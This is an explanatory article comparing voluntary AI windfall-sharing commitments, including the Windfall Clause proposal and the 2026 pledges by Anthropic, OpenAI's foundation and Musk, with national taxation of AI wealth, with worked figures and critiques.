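# Private windfall-sharing commitments and national taxation of AI wealth

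## What are windfall-sharing commitments, and why compare them with taxes?

A windfall-sharing commitment is a voluntary promise by a company or its owners to give away part of very large gains from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these commitments are legally binding, while others rely on the giver's word. Taxation is an older way to share the same wealth. Both take money from the winners of the AI boom and spend it on other people, so a commitment can be a good reason not to tax, but only if it would do what the tax would have done.

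The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its rival OpenAI put off its listing to 2027, Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). A listing puts a public price on shares and makes them much easier to sell, so wealth that existed on paper becomes something its owners can give away and governments can tax.

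### Where the wealth sits

AI creates wealth in four main places. The most familiar is company profit. A company can promise part of its yearly profit to charity, and nearly every government already taxes profit. For now, though, profit provides little to share or tax. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a strategist at the investment firm Truist says investors are asking harder questions about the sector's growing losses. A company that runs a loss generally owes no tax on profits, and a promise to share its profits would pay out nothing.

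Much of the wealth from AI so far is in shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and thousands of current and former employees stood to become millionaires on paper. Only the people who own those shares can give them away, not the company. Governments can tax the shares, but most tax only part of the gain, and only when the owner sells.

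Outside investors hold another large portion, and their wealth is in capital gains, the rise in a share's value since they bought it. Anthropic cannot sign a pledge on its investors' behalf, but a company's own promise still costs them money, because each dollar the company gives away would otherwise have belonged to its shareholders. Giving away new shares also costs them, because it shrinks their stake. If a company with 100 shares issues five more to a charity, each old share falls from 1% of the company to about 0.95%.

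Some of the wealth from AI goes to users. Someone who gets a contract checked for a few dollars instead of a few hundred gains the difference, which never appears in any company's accounts, so nobody can pledge it. A sales tax takes a share of what users pay, but not of what they gain beyond the price. These gains spread to some extent without a pledge or a tax, but Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, so a narrow part of the world's population is likely to get most of the benefit.

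A government can draw on more kinds of wealth than any single promise can, but only where it has a tax base, meaning income, wealth or activity it can tax. Kenya, for example, cannot tax the shares of founders who live in California. A promise covers only what the people making it own, but they can choose to send the money to Kenya.

### From a principle to a contract

The idea of promising this wealth in advance came before the wealth itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle": people should develop machines far more intelligent than humans only if everyone stands to gain from them, and only in pursuit of widely shared moral aims. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, part of the argument was that collaborating early has an advantage, because nobody yet knows who will gain the most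 from it.

Bostrom also suggested that a company might honour the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would be divided equally among all of humanity. He thought adopting the clause would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any firm could expect to get near the ceiling. He saw the voluntary version as a first step, after which states might write the principle into law and treaties.

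Six years later, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed that sketch into a full proposal. An AI firm, the signatory, would bind itself by contract to donate a rising share of its profits once they reached a set fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A schedule of brackets and rates, called the windfall function, would set the amount. The money would go to a distributor, a body that would pass it on. As a rough threshold, the proposal counts profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead defines a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI.

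O'Keefe and colleagues worried that AI could concentrate wealth. If machines do more of the work, a larger share of income goes to company owners rather than to wages, and ownership is already concentrated. AI might also favour a handful of very large firms, because data and skills that a system acquires in one field can carry over to others. The researchers did not claim that either would happen, but they wanted firms to commit early in case it did, because a firm that already expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

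According to the paper, signing could bring a firm goodwill among customers, make it easier to hire researchers who care about such commitments, and lower its political risk. The paper also describes earlier cases, including that of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Fearing criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

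### Four forms of sharing

A Windfall Clause is a contract, but other commitments to share wealth can be more or less binding. The least binding is a statement of intent, such as the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett. Billionaires who sign it say they will donate more than half of their wealth, but it does not bind them. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, pending stockholders' approval. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf saw that announcement in much the same way, calling it more an intention for the future than "an act now" in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

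A binding contract gives somebody the right to sue. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity for technology entrepreneurs, sign one to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a Windfall Clause would also bind a firm under American law. If the distributor of the money undertakes something in return, such as setting up programmes or publicising the gift, the clause is an ordinary contract. If it undertakes nothing, a court can still apply promissory estoppel, which holds people to promises on which they should have expected others to rely. American courts have traditionally applied this doctrine generously to charities, although courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, still ask for evidence that somebody acted on the promise.

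A transfer of shares leaves less to sue over, because the recipient owns them from the day they arrive. When Google filed for its 2004 listing, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it did so the next year. An equity pledge, a promise to give away shares instead of a part of yearly profits, is a statement of intent or a contract, depending on its wording, until the shares are transferred. The recipient then bears the risk that the shares will lose value, which can be large. Truist looked at 32 of the biggest listings ever and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan.

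A tax can copy the Windfall Clause's design almost exactly, and it needs only the legislature's consent. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a later proposal by Bostrom, would let the public and foreign governments buy into the companies that build artificial general intelligence. One reply in the discussion of that proposal suggests adding a tax bracket for extreme gains, such as an extra ten percentage points on income or capital gains above a trillion dollars, or above 1% of a country's output. Like the Windfall Clause, this tax would have a threshold and a marginal rate (the share taken from the next dollar, not from all of them). Unlike the Clause, it would be compulsory, and the money would go to a treasury.

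### Substitute or complement

Suppose a town plans a tax to pay for a flood wall. If a factory owner builds the wall at her own expense and the town drops the tax, her gift is a substitute for the tax. If she instead pays for a clinic in a poorer country, where the town would never have sent money, her gift is a complement, because the town still needs the tax to build its wall. In a bad case that at first looks like a substitute, she promises to build the wall and the town drops the tax, but she never builds it.

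O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not intend the Windfall Clause as a substitute for taxation. A private contract cannot override tax law, so states remain free to tax the windfall. They acknowledge that measures from democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones, and that firms might comply more reliably with a tax because states can punish those that refuse.

They also give reasons to prefer the clause to a tax in some circumstances. They did not think it politically feasible to tax an AI windfall and distribute it across the world, whereas discussion of voluntary commitments could start immediately. Firms might accept a donation more readily than a tax, because companies earn little goodwill by obeying tax law. A commitment that a firm signs before it is rich avoids the lobbying that a later tax would face. National taxes mostly benefit the taxing nation's citizens.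 They argue that the best charities do more good per dollar than national governments.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The feasibility argument applies to a worldwide tax with worldwide distribution, not to an ordinary national tax on profits or capital gains. The lobbying argument also applies to the clause, since, as the paper concedes, a firm rich enough to defeat a tax bill may be rich enough to get out of a contract. The claim about charities depends on a distributor that nobody had built and that the paper only sketched. The point about nationality seems the hardest to answer, and it also supports using the clause alongside national taxes, since it describes work that those taxes mostly leave undone.

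Elsewhere the same authors suggest that governments may be less inclined to tax a signatory heavily or seize its assets, and they count this among the firm's reasons to sign. The clause cannot legally stop a tax, but it may make one politically less likely. If they are right, a commitment that its designers meant as a complement to taxes could end up displacing them, whether or not it ever pays out. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on what people mean when they talk of making AI more democratic, treats the clause as a middle way, out of concern that taxes may prove insufficient against monopoly profits.

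### Five tests

Whether a commitment can replace a tax depends first on how much money it raises and when. A tax on profits raises money in any year there are profits. A promise that takes effect only when a company's profits reach 1% of gross world product may pay nothing for decades, or may never pay, and workers who lose their jobs before then would get nothing from it. Gifts of shares can come sooner, though their value changes with the market.

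The second test is how well the money is spent. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish doing the most good per dollar anywhere from repairing the particular harms of AI, such as unemployment. A malaria programme might do a lot of good per dollar without helping a translator in Ohio who has lost her work to AI.

A separate question is who receives the money, especially which countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij name the Windfall Clause as one mechanism of international AI benefit-sharing, which they define as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. They are wary of the word "sharing" because it can hide dependency, and they note that earlier schemes, such as those in global health, rarely shifted the balance of power between countries.

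Fourth, a Windfall Clause would be unusually hard to enforce, because a firm that owed large sums under it would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world. A government trying to collect a tax would face the same firm, but the government would have courts, police and the power to change the law.

The last test is who decides how the money is spent. Legislators answer to voters, however imperfectly, while the AI companies that had sketched sharing plans by October 2026 had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to give the public a voice, including electing some of the people who spend the windfall and letting individuals challenge its management in court. They also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to make them willing to sign. These suggestions are in tension. A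 tax doesn't need a firm's agreement, so legislators don't have to offer it influence over the spending in return.

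## How does a windfall clause work, and how much would it raise?

A company pays nothing when it signs a Windfall Clause. Each year afterwards, it adds up its profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and divides the total by gross world product. The windfall function converts that percentage into the amount the company pays to the distributor.

An appendix to *The Windfall Clause* sketches three possible distributors: a fund that makes grants, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that pays for AI projects that support the United Nations' development goals. The windfall function, which determines how much money there is to distribute, is much more developed.

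### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues had six aims for the function, including transparency, scale-sensitivity and adequacy. Transparency means that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has paid what it owes. Scale-sensitivity ties the payment to the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world. Adequacy means that payments are large enough to make a real difference to problems such as mass unemployment.

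The other three aims concern the company's behaviour. Pre-windfall commitment means that the company pays small amounts as it approaches a windfall, which gives everyone practice and provides evidence for a court that the company meant its promise. Incentive alignment means that a company always keeps more money if it earns more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down. Competitiveness means that signing should not badly weaken a company against rivals that haven't signed, for example by driving investors to them.

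The researchers drew up a simple schedule to show that one could roughly meet all six aims. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. These are marginal rates, as in an income tax. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. The schedule was not a firm proposal, and Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020) that he would be very surprised if it turned out to be the right function.

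The researchers' main example is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or about 9.8% of its profits.

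That comes to only about $61 a year for each of eight billion people. A tax of 21%, the American federal rate on company profits, would raise $1.05 trillion from the same company, more than twice as much, because it applies from the first dollar of profit. The company would normally owe both, a total of about $1.54 trillion, or 31% of its profits, ignoring any deduction for the donation. In some cases, the proposal would allow a new tax to replace the clause.

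At lower profits, the gap between the clause and the tax is much wider. A company whose profits equal 1% of world output, the rough threshold for a windfall, owes nothing on the first tenth of its profits and 1% on the rest. In total it owes 0.9% of its profits, compared with 21% under the tax. The clause takes as large a share as the tax only once profits reach about 11% of world output.

The payment also depends on how fast everyone else gets richer. Suppose AI made the world economy of 2060 twice as large as in the example, while the company still earned $5 trillion. Its profits would then be just under 1% of world output, and it would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. Scale-sensitivity is meant to have this effect, since $5 trillion is less of a windfall in a richer world. But a worker who has lost her job to AI would need just as much help, and the clause would provide less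 than a tenth as much money.

### Where the thresholds are today

In April, the International Monetary Fund projected that world output would reach $126.3 trillion in 2026, up from $118.2 trillion in 2025 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026). On that basis, a signatory would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed $126 billion. The 20% rate would start at $1.26 trillion, and the 50% rate at $12.6 trillion.

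| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in 2026 | Owed under the clause | Share of profits owed | 21% tax on the same profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $126 billion | nothing | 0% | $27 billion |
| 0.2% | $253 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.5% | $53 billion |
| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $11.4 billion | 0.9% | $265 billion |
| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $264 billion | 10.5% | $530 billion |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion | 18.1% | $2.65 trillion |
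| 20% | $25.3 trillion | $8.60 trillion | 34.0% | $5.30 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues found that Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm that would have owed anything on its 2018 profits. Apple, the second most profitable, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate. That is still true, since no company has earned close to $1.26 trillion in a year. Today's most profitable companies fall in the two lowest brackets, where they would owe nothing or well under 1% of their profits.

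These thresholds use market exchange rates. Economists also measure world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries, and by that measure the IMF projects $222.8 trillion for 2026. A company with $2 trillion in profits would owe about $159 billion at market exchange rates but about $18 billion at purchasing power parity. A contract would need to specify which measure to use, and *The Windfall Clause* suggests relying on the estimates of a body such as the World Bank.

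Profit may not be the best measure either. A company can lower its profits by spending more, and one that spends everything it earns on staff and research would owe nothing, however valuable it became. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe said he was increasingly drawn to a trigger based on market value, because companies have much less reason to push their share price down.

A trigger based on market value could take effect much sooner than one based on profit. The value of the founders' stake at Anthropic's November listing implies that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 1.2% of this year's gross world product. If the 1% threshold applied to market value, Anthropic would already have crossed it. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. It could pay in shares instead, and the proposal mentions bonds that the distributor could convert into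 shares once the company reached a windfall.

### Why would a company sign?

*The Windfall Clause* lists goodwill, recruitment and lower political risk as the main commercial reasons for a company to sign. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some have already protested against their employers' uses of AI. The proposal cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A foreign government that expects a share of the windfall has less reason to seize the company's local operations, and other countries that expect a share might object if it did.

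The company would get these benefits as soon as it signed, long before it had to pay anything. Even without the clause, it might not have kept all the money, because governments would be under strong pressure to tax AI firms heavily or nationalise them if AI put huge numbers of people out of work while a few firms grew extremely rich. O'Keefe also told the Future of Life Institute that much would depend on whether managers and employees simply liked the idea.

 

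The evidence on goodwill may not apply to the windfall clause. The wage study compared companies by their reputation for social responsibility, not by whether they had promised to share a windfall, and companies with good reputations may differ from others in many ways that affect pay. Nobody knows whether customers and researchers would be as impressed by a promise that may never cost anything.

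This low cost is a large part of the case for signing. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. They took 10% off the value of a payment for each year of delay, because shareholders care much less about money in forty years than about money now. On that basis, payments of $488.12 billion a year, starting in 2060 and continuing forever, were worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them had an expected cost of about $649 million. (Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $447 million.

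The estimated cost is much higher if a windfall is more likely or expected sooner. For a company with a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the researchers' method gives a cost of about $170 billion. The researchers wanted companies to commit early for this reason.

They also concluded from this that if managers act in their shareholders' interests, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The clause would then tend to attract companies that will never owe much, while those most likely to earn a windfall stay out. A tax avoids this problem because it is mandatory for every company it covers.

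### Could signing make the AI race safer?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They found a different reason to sign, which is that sharing the prize could make companies less reckless in trying to win it.

In the model, companies compete to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone, so a level of 0.4 would mean a 60% chance of disaster.

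The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a company minds losing. At 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4.

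If all the companies pledge part of the prize to good causes, winning is worth less and losing hurts less, because those causes get their share whoever wins. The effect depends on "donation enmity", which measures on the same scale how much the companies dislike giving the money away. If they pledge a share *p* of the prize and donation enmity is *d*, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*).

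If the companies in the example pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. On a scale where winning the whole prize safely is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, and a loser's from 0.20 to about 0.47.

Bova and colleagues first considered companies that choose a clause before anyone knows who is ahead. In this case, pledging the entire prize makes the race completely safe. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, both do better by making that pledge if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. The limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, which happens when there are more competitors, their capabilities are closer together or they mind losing more. With enough competitors, companies would sign even if they would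 rather see a rival win than donate the prize.

The researchers then let the companies choose after learning each other's capabilities. At least one possible clause benefits everyone whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less, unless the leader would be fully safe anyway. They concluded that companies would rarely want to withdraw from a clause partway through the race.

That conclusion is too strong for races with a clear leader. Under the paper's own equations, a company far enough ahead to take full safety precautions without a clause only loses by donating. In the paper's standard two-company race, the equations imply that the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a company with a clear path to a windfall would be reluctant to sign.

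The model also assumes that the winner pays. It tests whether companies would want to leave the clause during the race, but not whether the winner would hand over the money afterwards, when it has the most to lose by paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but argue that companies gain so much from the clause that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. The model doesn't include any such way. It also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

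The size of the pledge matters too. The complete safety in the early version comes from giving away the whole prize, but the company in the 2060 example gives away only about a tenth of its profits. In the race with a lead of 0.2, a pledge of one-tenth would raise the winner's safety only from 0.40 to about 0.44. The rates in *The Windfall Clause* would have to be far higher to make the race much safer.

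### Does the clause act too late?

*Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation Huang co-founded, argues that a windfall clause may be hard to enforce once it requires large payments. By then, a single company would be earning more than 1% of everything the world produces. Wealth on that scale usually brings political power, which the company could use to overturn or ignore the contract. Workers replaced by AI would also have lost much of their bargaining power, because the company's owners would no longer need their labour.

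Huang and Manning also expect that governments would probably split up, regulate or even nationalise an AI company before the clause took effect. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenues of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the United States broke it up. If Huang and Manning are right, the clause might never pay out. But the Bell breakup also suggests that governments can restrain very large companies with powers they already have, which makes taxing AI companies look more feasible.

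The essay says that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, which is a tenth of the correct figure. Under the proposed brackets, the company would donate 1.81% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. The correction doesn't affect the objection about timing, which depends on when the payments start.

CIP's alternative is "predistribution", or giving more people the means to benefit from AI before the wealth concentrates. Huang and Manning suggest wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power and tools that extend workers' abilities instead of replacing them. They accept that redistribution may still be necessary. Like a windfall clause, a profits tax redistributes money after companies earn it, but the tax can start years earlier, while companies are still of ordinary size.

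O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold high because they designed the clause for one extreme scenario and wanted other policies to deal with the rest. They also thought a high threshold would make companies more willing to sign. They compared the clause with a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies right away. The fund would have an effect sooner, but a company would expect it to cost more, because it is more likely to have to meet an early obligation than a distant one.

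They add that the clause could do some good even if it never paid out, because people might worry less about AI if they knew they would share in a windfall. That may be true, but reassurance would not replace the income of people who lost their jobs.

Lowering the threshold would bring in money sooner. If the 20% rate started at 0.1% of world output, a company with profits of $253 billion in 2026 would owe about $25 billion, a tenth of its profits, instead of $1.3 billion. But its directors could no longer tell shareholders that the promise would probably cost them nothing.

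## What have AI companies and their founders promised so far?

The largest commitments so far are promises of shares rather than yearly profits. Anthropic and its staff have made three. The seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, the company matches shares that employees donate, and it has put 5% of its stock into a new fund. At the listing price of $83 a share, the three commitments total about $248 billion, based on figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

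OpenAI's main commitment is older, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns about 26% of the company. Elon Musk has also promised some of his shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

| Commitment | Size | What triggers it | Who benefits | Legal form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion | Each founder's own decision | Undecided | Statement of intent | Each founder |
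| Anthropic's employee match | About $20 billion in employees' shares and $46 billion in matching shares | An employee's pledge of shares | Causes that employees choose | Company plan, often paying into charitable accounts | Anthropic sets the terms |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, about $70 billion, with possible additions | Anthropic's decision to spend | Nonprofits or "specific populations", not yet named | Company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic |
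| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, about $130 billion | The foundation's decision to spend | Recipients of its grants | Nonprofit | The foundation's board |
| Musk's pledge | SpaceX shares, about $10 billion | Musk's own decision | American children | Personal promise | Musk |

### The founders' pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' 80% giving pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The company repeated the pledge in its S-1, the document a US company files before listing its shares. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares between them. In late October, 80% of those shares were worth about $79 billion at the price investors had paid in the last private funding round.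 At the listing price three weeks later, the same 80% was worth $112 billion.

According to the S-1, the founders made these pledges voluntarily and can revoke them, so the law doesn't oblige them to give anything. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They can give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles, so a founder could keep the promise by moving shares into their own foundation years before the money reached anyone else.

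The founders cannot give away most of this money soon because a lock-up bars them from selling their shares for up to a year after the listing, although they may be able to sell some after about six months. At least one founder plans to give earlier. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that this donation would go within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

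Unlike founders at most companies, Anthropic's founders could give away four-fifths of their shares without losing most of their voting power. A company called Founder LLC holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Founders keep that vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they had at the listing. They could therefore donate 98% of those shares and still help control the company, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

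This arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep, because the founders don't have to choose between giving and staying in charge. It also means the pledge would spread Anthropic's wealth much more widely than control of the company.

### The employee match

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in its donation programme. The company adds three of its own shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, charities eventually receive 4,000, and Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the extra 3,000.

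Canelakes reports that the news site TechCrunch estimated employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares. Those figures use a price of $95 a share, roughly where the stock traded early on its first day. That is about 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

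The terms are more definite than the founders' pledges because written plan documents set the rate. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, the shares may go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that make grants on the donor's recommendation. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so money donated in 2027 could still take years to reach a working charity.

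Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides such accounts and works with Anthropic. He expects this generation of donors to give faster than earlier ones, and argued in WFTV's report that people who work in AI can already see its effects. He may be right, but his company has a commercial interest in the accounts being seen as a quick route to charity.

The employees also choose the causes. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Nonprofits that work on global health and animal welfare are already preparing for larger donations. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have no particular claim on this money, however generous the match.

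### A fund inside the company

The Public Benefit Fund comes closer to serving the purpose of a tax. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives instability for workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. None of the shares will fund lobbying or political giving.

When Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, its stockholders still had to approve it. The S-1 shows that the company has since contributed 846.8 million shares, which suggests that the stockholders agreed. This number equals 5% of all shares at the end of June, including those that employees and others had a right to receive. At the listing price, the contributed shares were worth about $70 billion. They made up about 4.7% of the company by then, because Anthropic had issued more shares since June.

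Anthropic owns all of the fund, which is a limited liability company, so the shares have only moved from Anthropic to a company it controls. Other shareholders give up little until the fund sells the shares or transfers them to someone else, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet demand a payment.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and longtime AI expert, objected to this, accusing Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control" in comments reported by Boston 25 News. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said the plans were too abstract to discuss properly. He urged Anthropic to support effective existing nonprofits and to avoid the arrogance of earlier technology donors who assumed their professional expertise made them wise about charity.

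Marcus is right about control, because Anthropic can for now decide when to spend the fund, how much and on whom, though it has promised more details about how it will govern it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, saw a more modest benefit in the announcement, which was that investors could "know what they're buying". They need to know because the fund's spending will come at their expense.

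### How large could the fund become?

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could therefore own a larger share of the company as it grew, just as a windfall function takes a larger share of bigger profits. Unlike the increases under a windfall function, these additions are optional. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* pointed out that, as of October, the company had not disclosed the baseline, how it would count the rises or whether the fund's stake had a ceiling.

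TechCrunch has since reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, according to Canelakes. The first addition could then come at $124.50 a share. After that, the method of counting matters. Suppose that Anthropic's value rises from $1.5 trillion at the listing to $3.2 trillion. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, the company passes steps at $2.25 trillion and $3 trillion, and the fund could hold 9%, or $288 billion. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the second step comes at about $3.4 trillion. The fund could then hold only 7%, or $224 billion. (These sums assume that new shares don't dilute the fund's stake.)

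The choice of baseline matters just as much. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. With a baseline of $965 billion, the listing alone would have passed the first step, and the board could have added shares worth about $30 billion. Anthropic was briefly worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that value, the fund could have held 9% ($180 billion) under one method of counting and 7% ($140 billion) under the other with the lower baseline. It stays at 5% ($100 billion) with the listing price as the baseline.

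Even the term "value" could mean either a company's total value or its price per share. Selling new shares can raise the total without raising the share price. Anthropic's listing price was about 41% above the last private price per share, but its total value was about 55% above $965 billion. The listing would have passed the first step by total value but not by share price. A legislature that wrote a tax this way would have to settle such questions before anyone could work out what they owed.

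The value of the shares also changes quickly. Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 at the close of the first trading day to $87.64 the following Monday, and the fund lost about $8 billion on paper in two trading sessions.

### Foundations, LLCs and direct pledges

The legal vehicle affects how much of this wealth reaches people and how much outsiders can see. An American private foundation has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year. If Anthropic had put its $70 billion of shares into one, the foundation would have to pay out roughly $3.5 billion a year. The LLC has no minimum and has to disclose less.

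The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press that an LLC could also make payouts to individuals that would be impossible through a standard American charity. The fund will need that freedom if it ends up paying workers who have lost their jobs to AI. But Mittendorf warned that spending outside traditional charity puts a company in a "gray area", because it becomes harder to tell how the public benefits.

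Katherina Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy made a similar point about flexibility. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has used an LLC for his philanthropy, whereas Bill Gates and Michael Dell, who made their money in the personal computer boom, set up foundations. Using an LLC also means losing some tax advantages, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

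Donor-advised funds sit between the two, since the donor gives up ownership of the money but doesn't have to distribute a minimum amount each year. With a direct pledge, like that of Anthropic's founders, the donor keeps everything until they act on the pledge, which they may do through any of the other forms or not at all.

Anthropic could keep the LLC and its flexibility while promising to spend at least 5% of the fund each year, publish every payment and give outsiders some say over the recipients. That would answer much of the criticism without ruling out payments to individuals. By late November, the company had not announced any timetable for distributing money.

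### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's in that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns the shares. The foundation can also appoint the company's board. Olson put its 26% stake at about $130 billion in October, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Each $100 billion increase in OpenAI's value would add $26 billion to the stake.

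The foundation received this stake in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured after dropping an earlier cap on its investors' profits. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. As with Anthropic's possible 2% additions, the nonprofit's portion would grow if the company did extremely well, but the condition is far more demanding and the wait is much longer.

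The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of what it owns. At the restructuring, OpenAI said that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. In December 2025, the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits. In 2026, as it built up its capacity to make grants, it committed $1 billion, less than 1% of the value of its stake. If it paid out 5% a year, the minimum for a private foundation, it would give $6.5 billion.

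Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which has not yet gone public, so large grants are harder to fund. Once OpenAI goes public, it should be much clearer whether the foundation is giving slowly because it lacks cash or because it prefers to keep its stake.

### Promises from other AI leaders

Musk made his pledge in October 2026, the same week Anthropic's fund was in the news. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai put the pledge at $10 billion in shares for children in the United States. Divided equally among the country's roughly 70 million children, that would be about $140 each. Unlike Anthropic's employee match, the gift would go to a whole age group, much as a public benefit does, but only within the United States.

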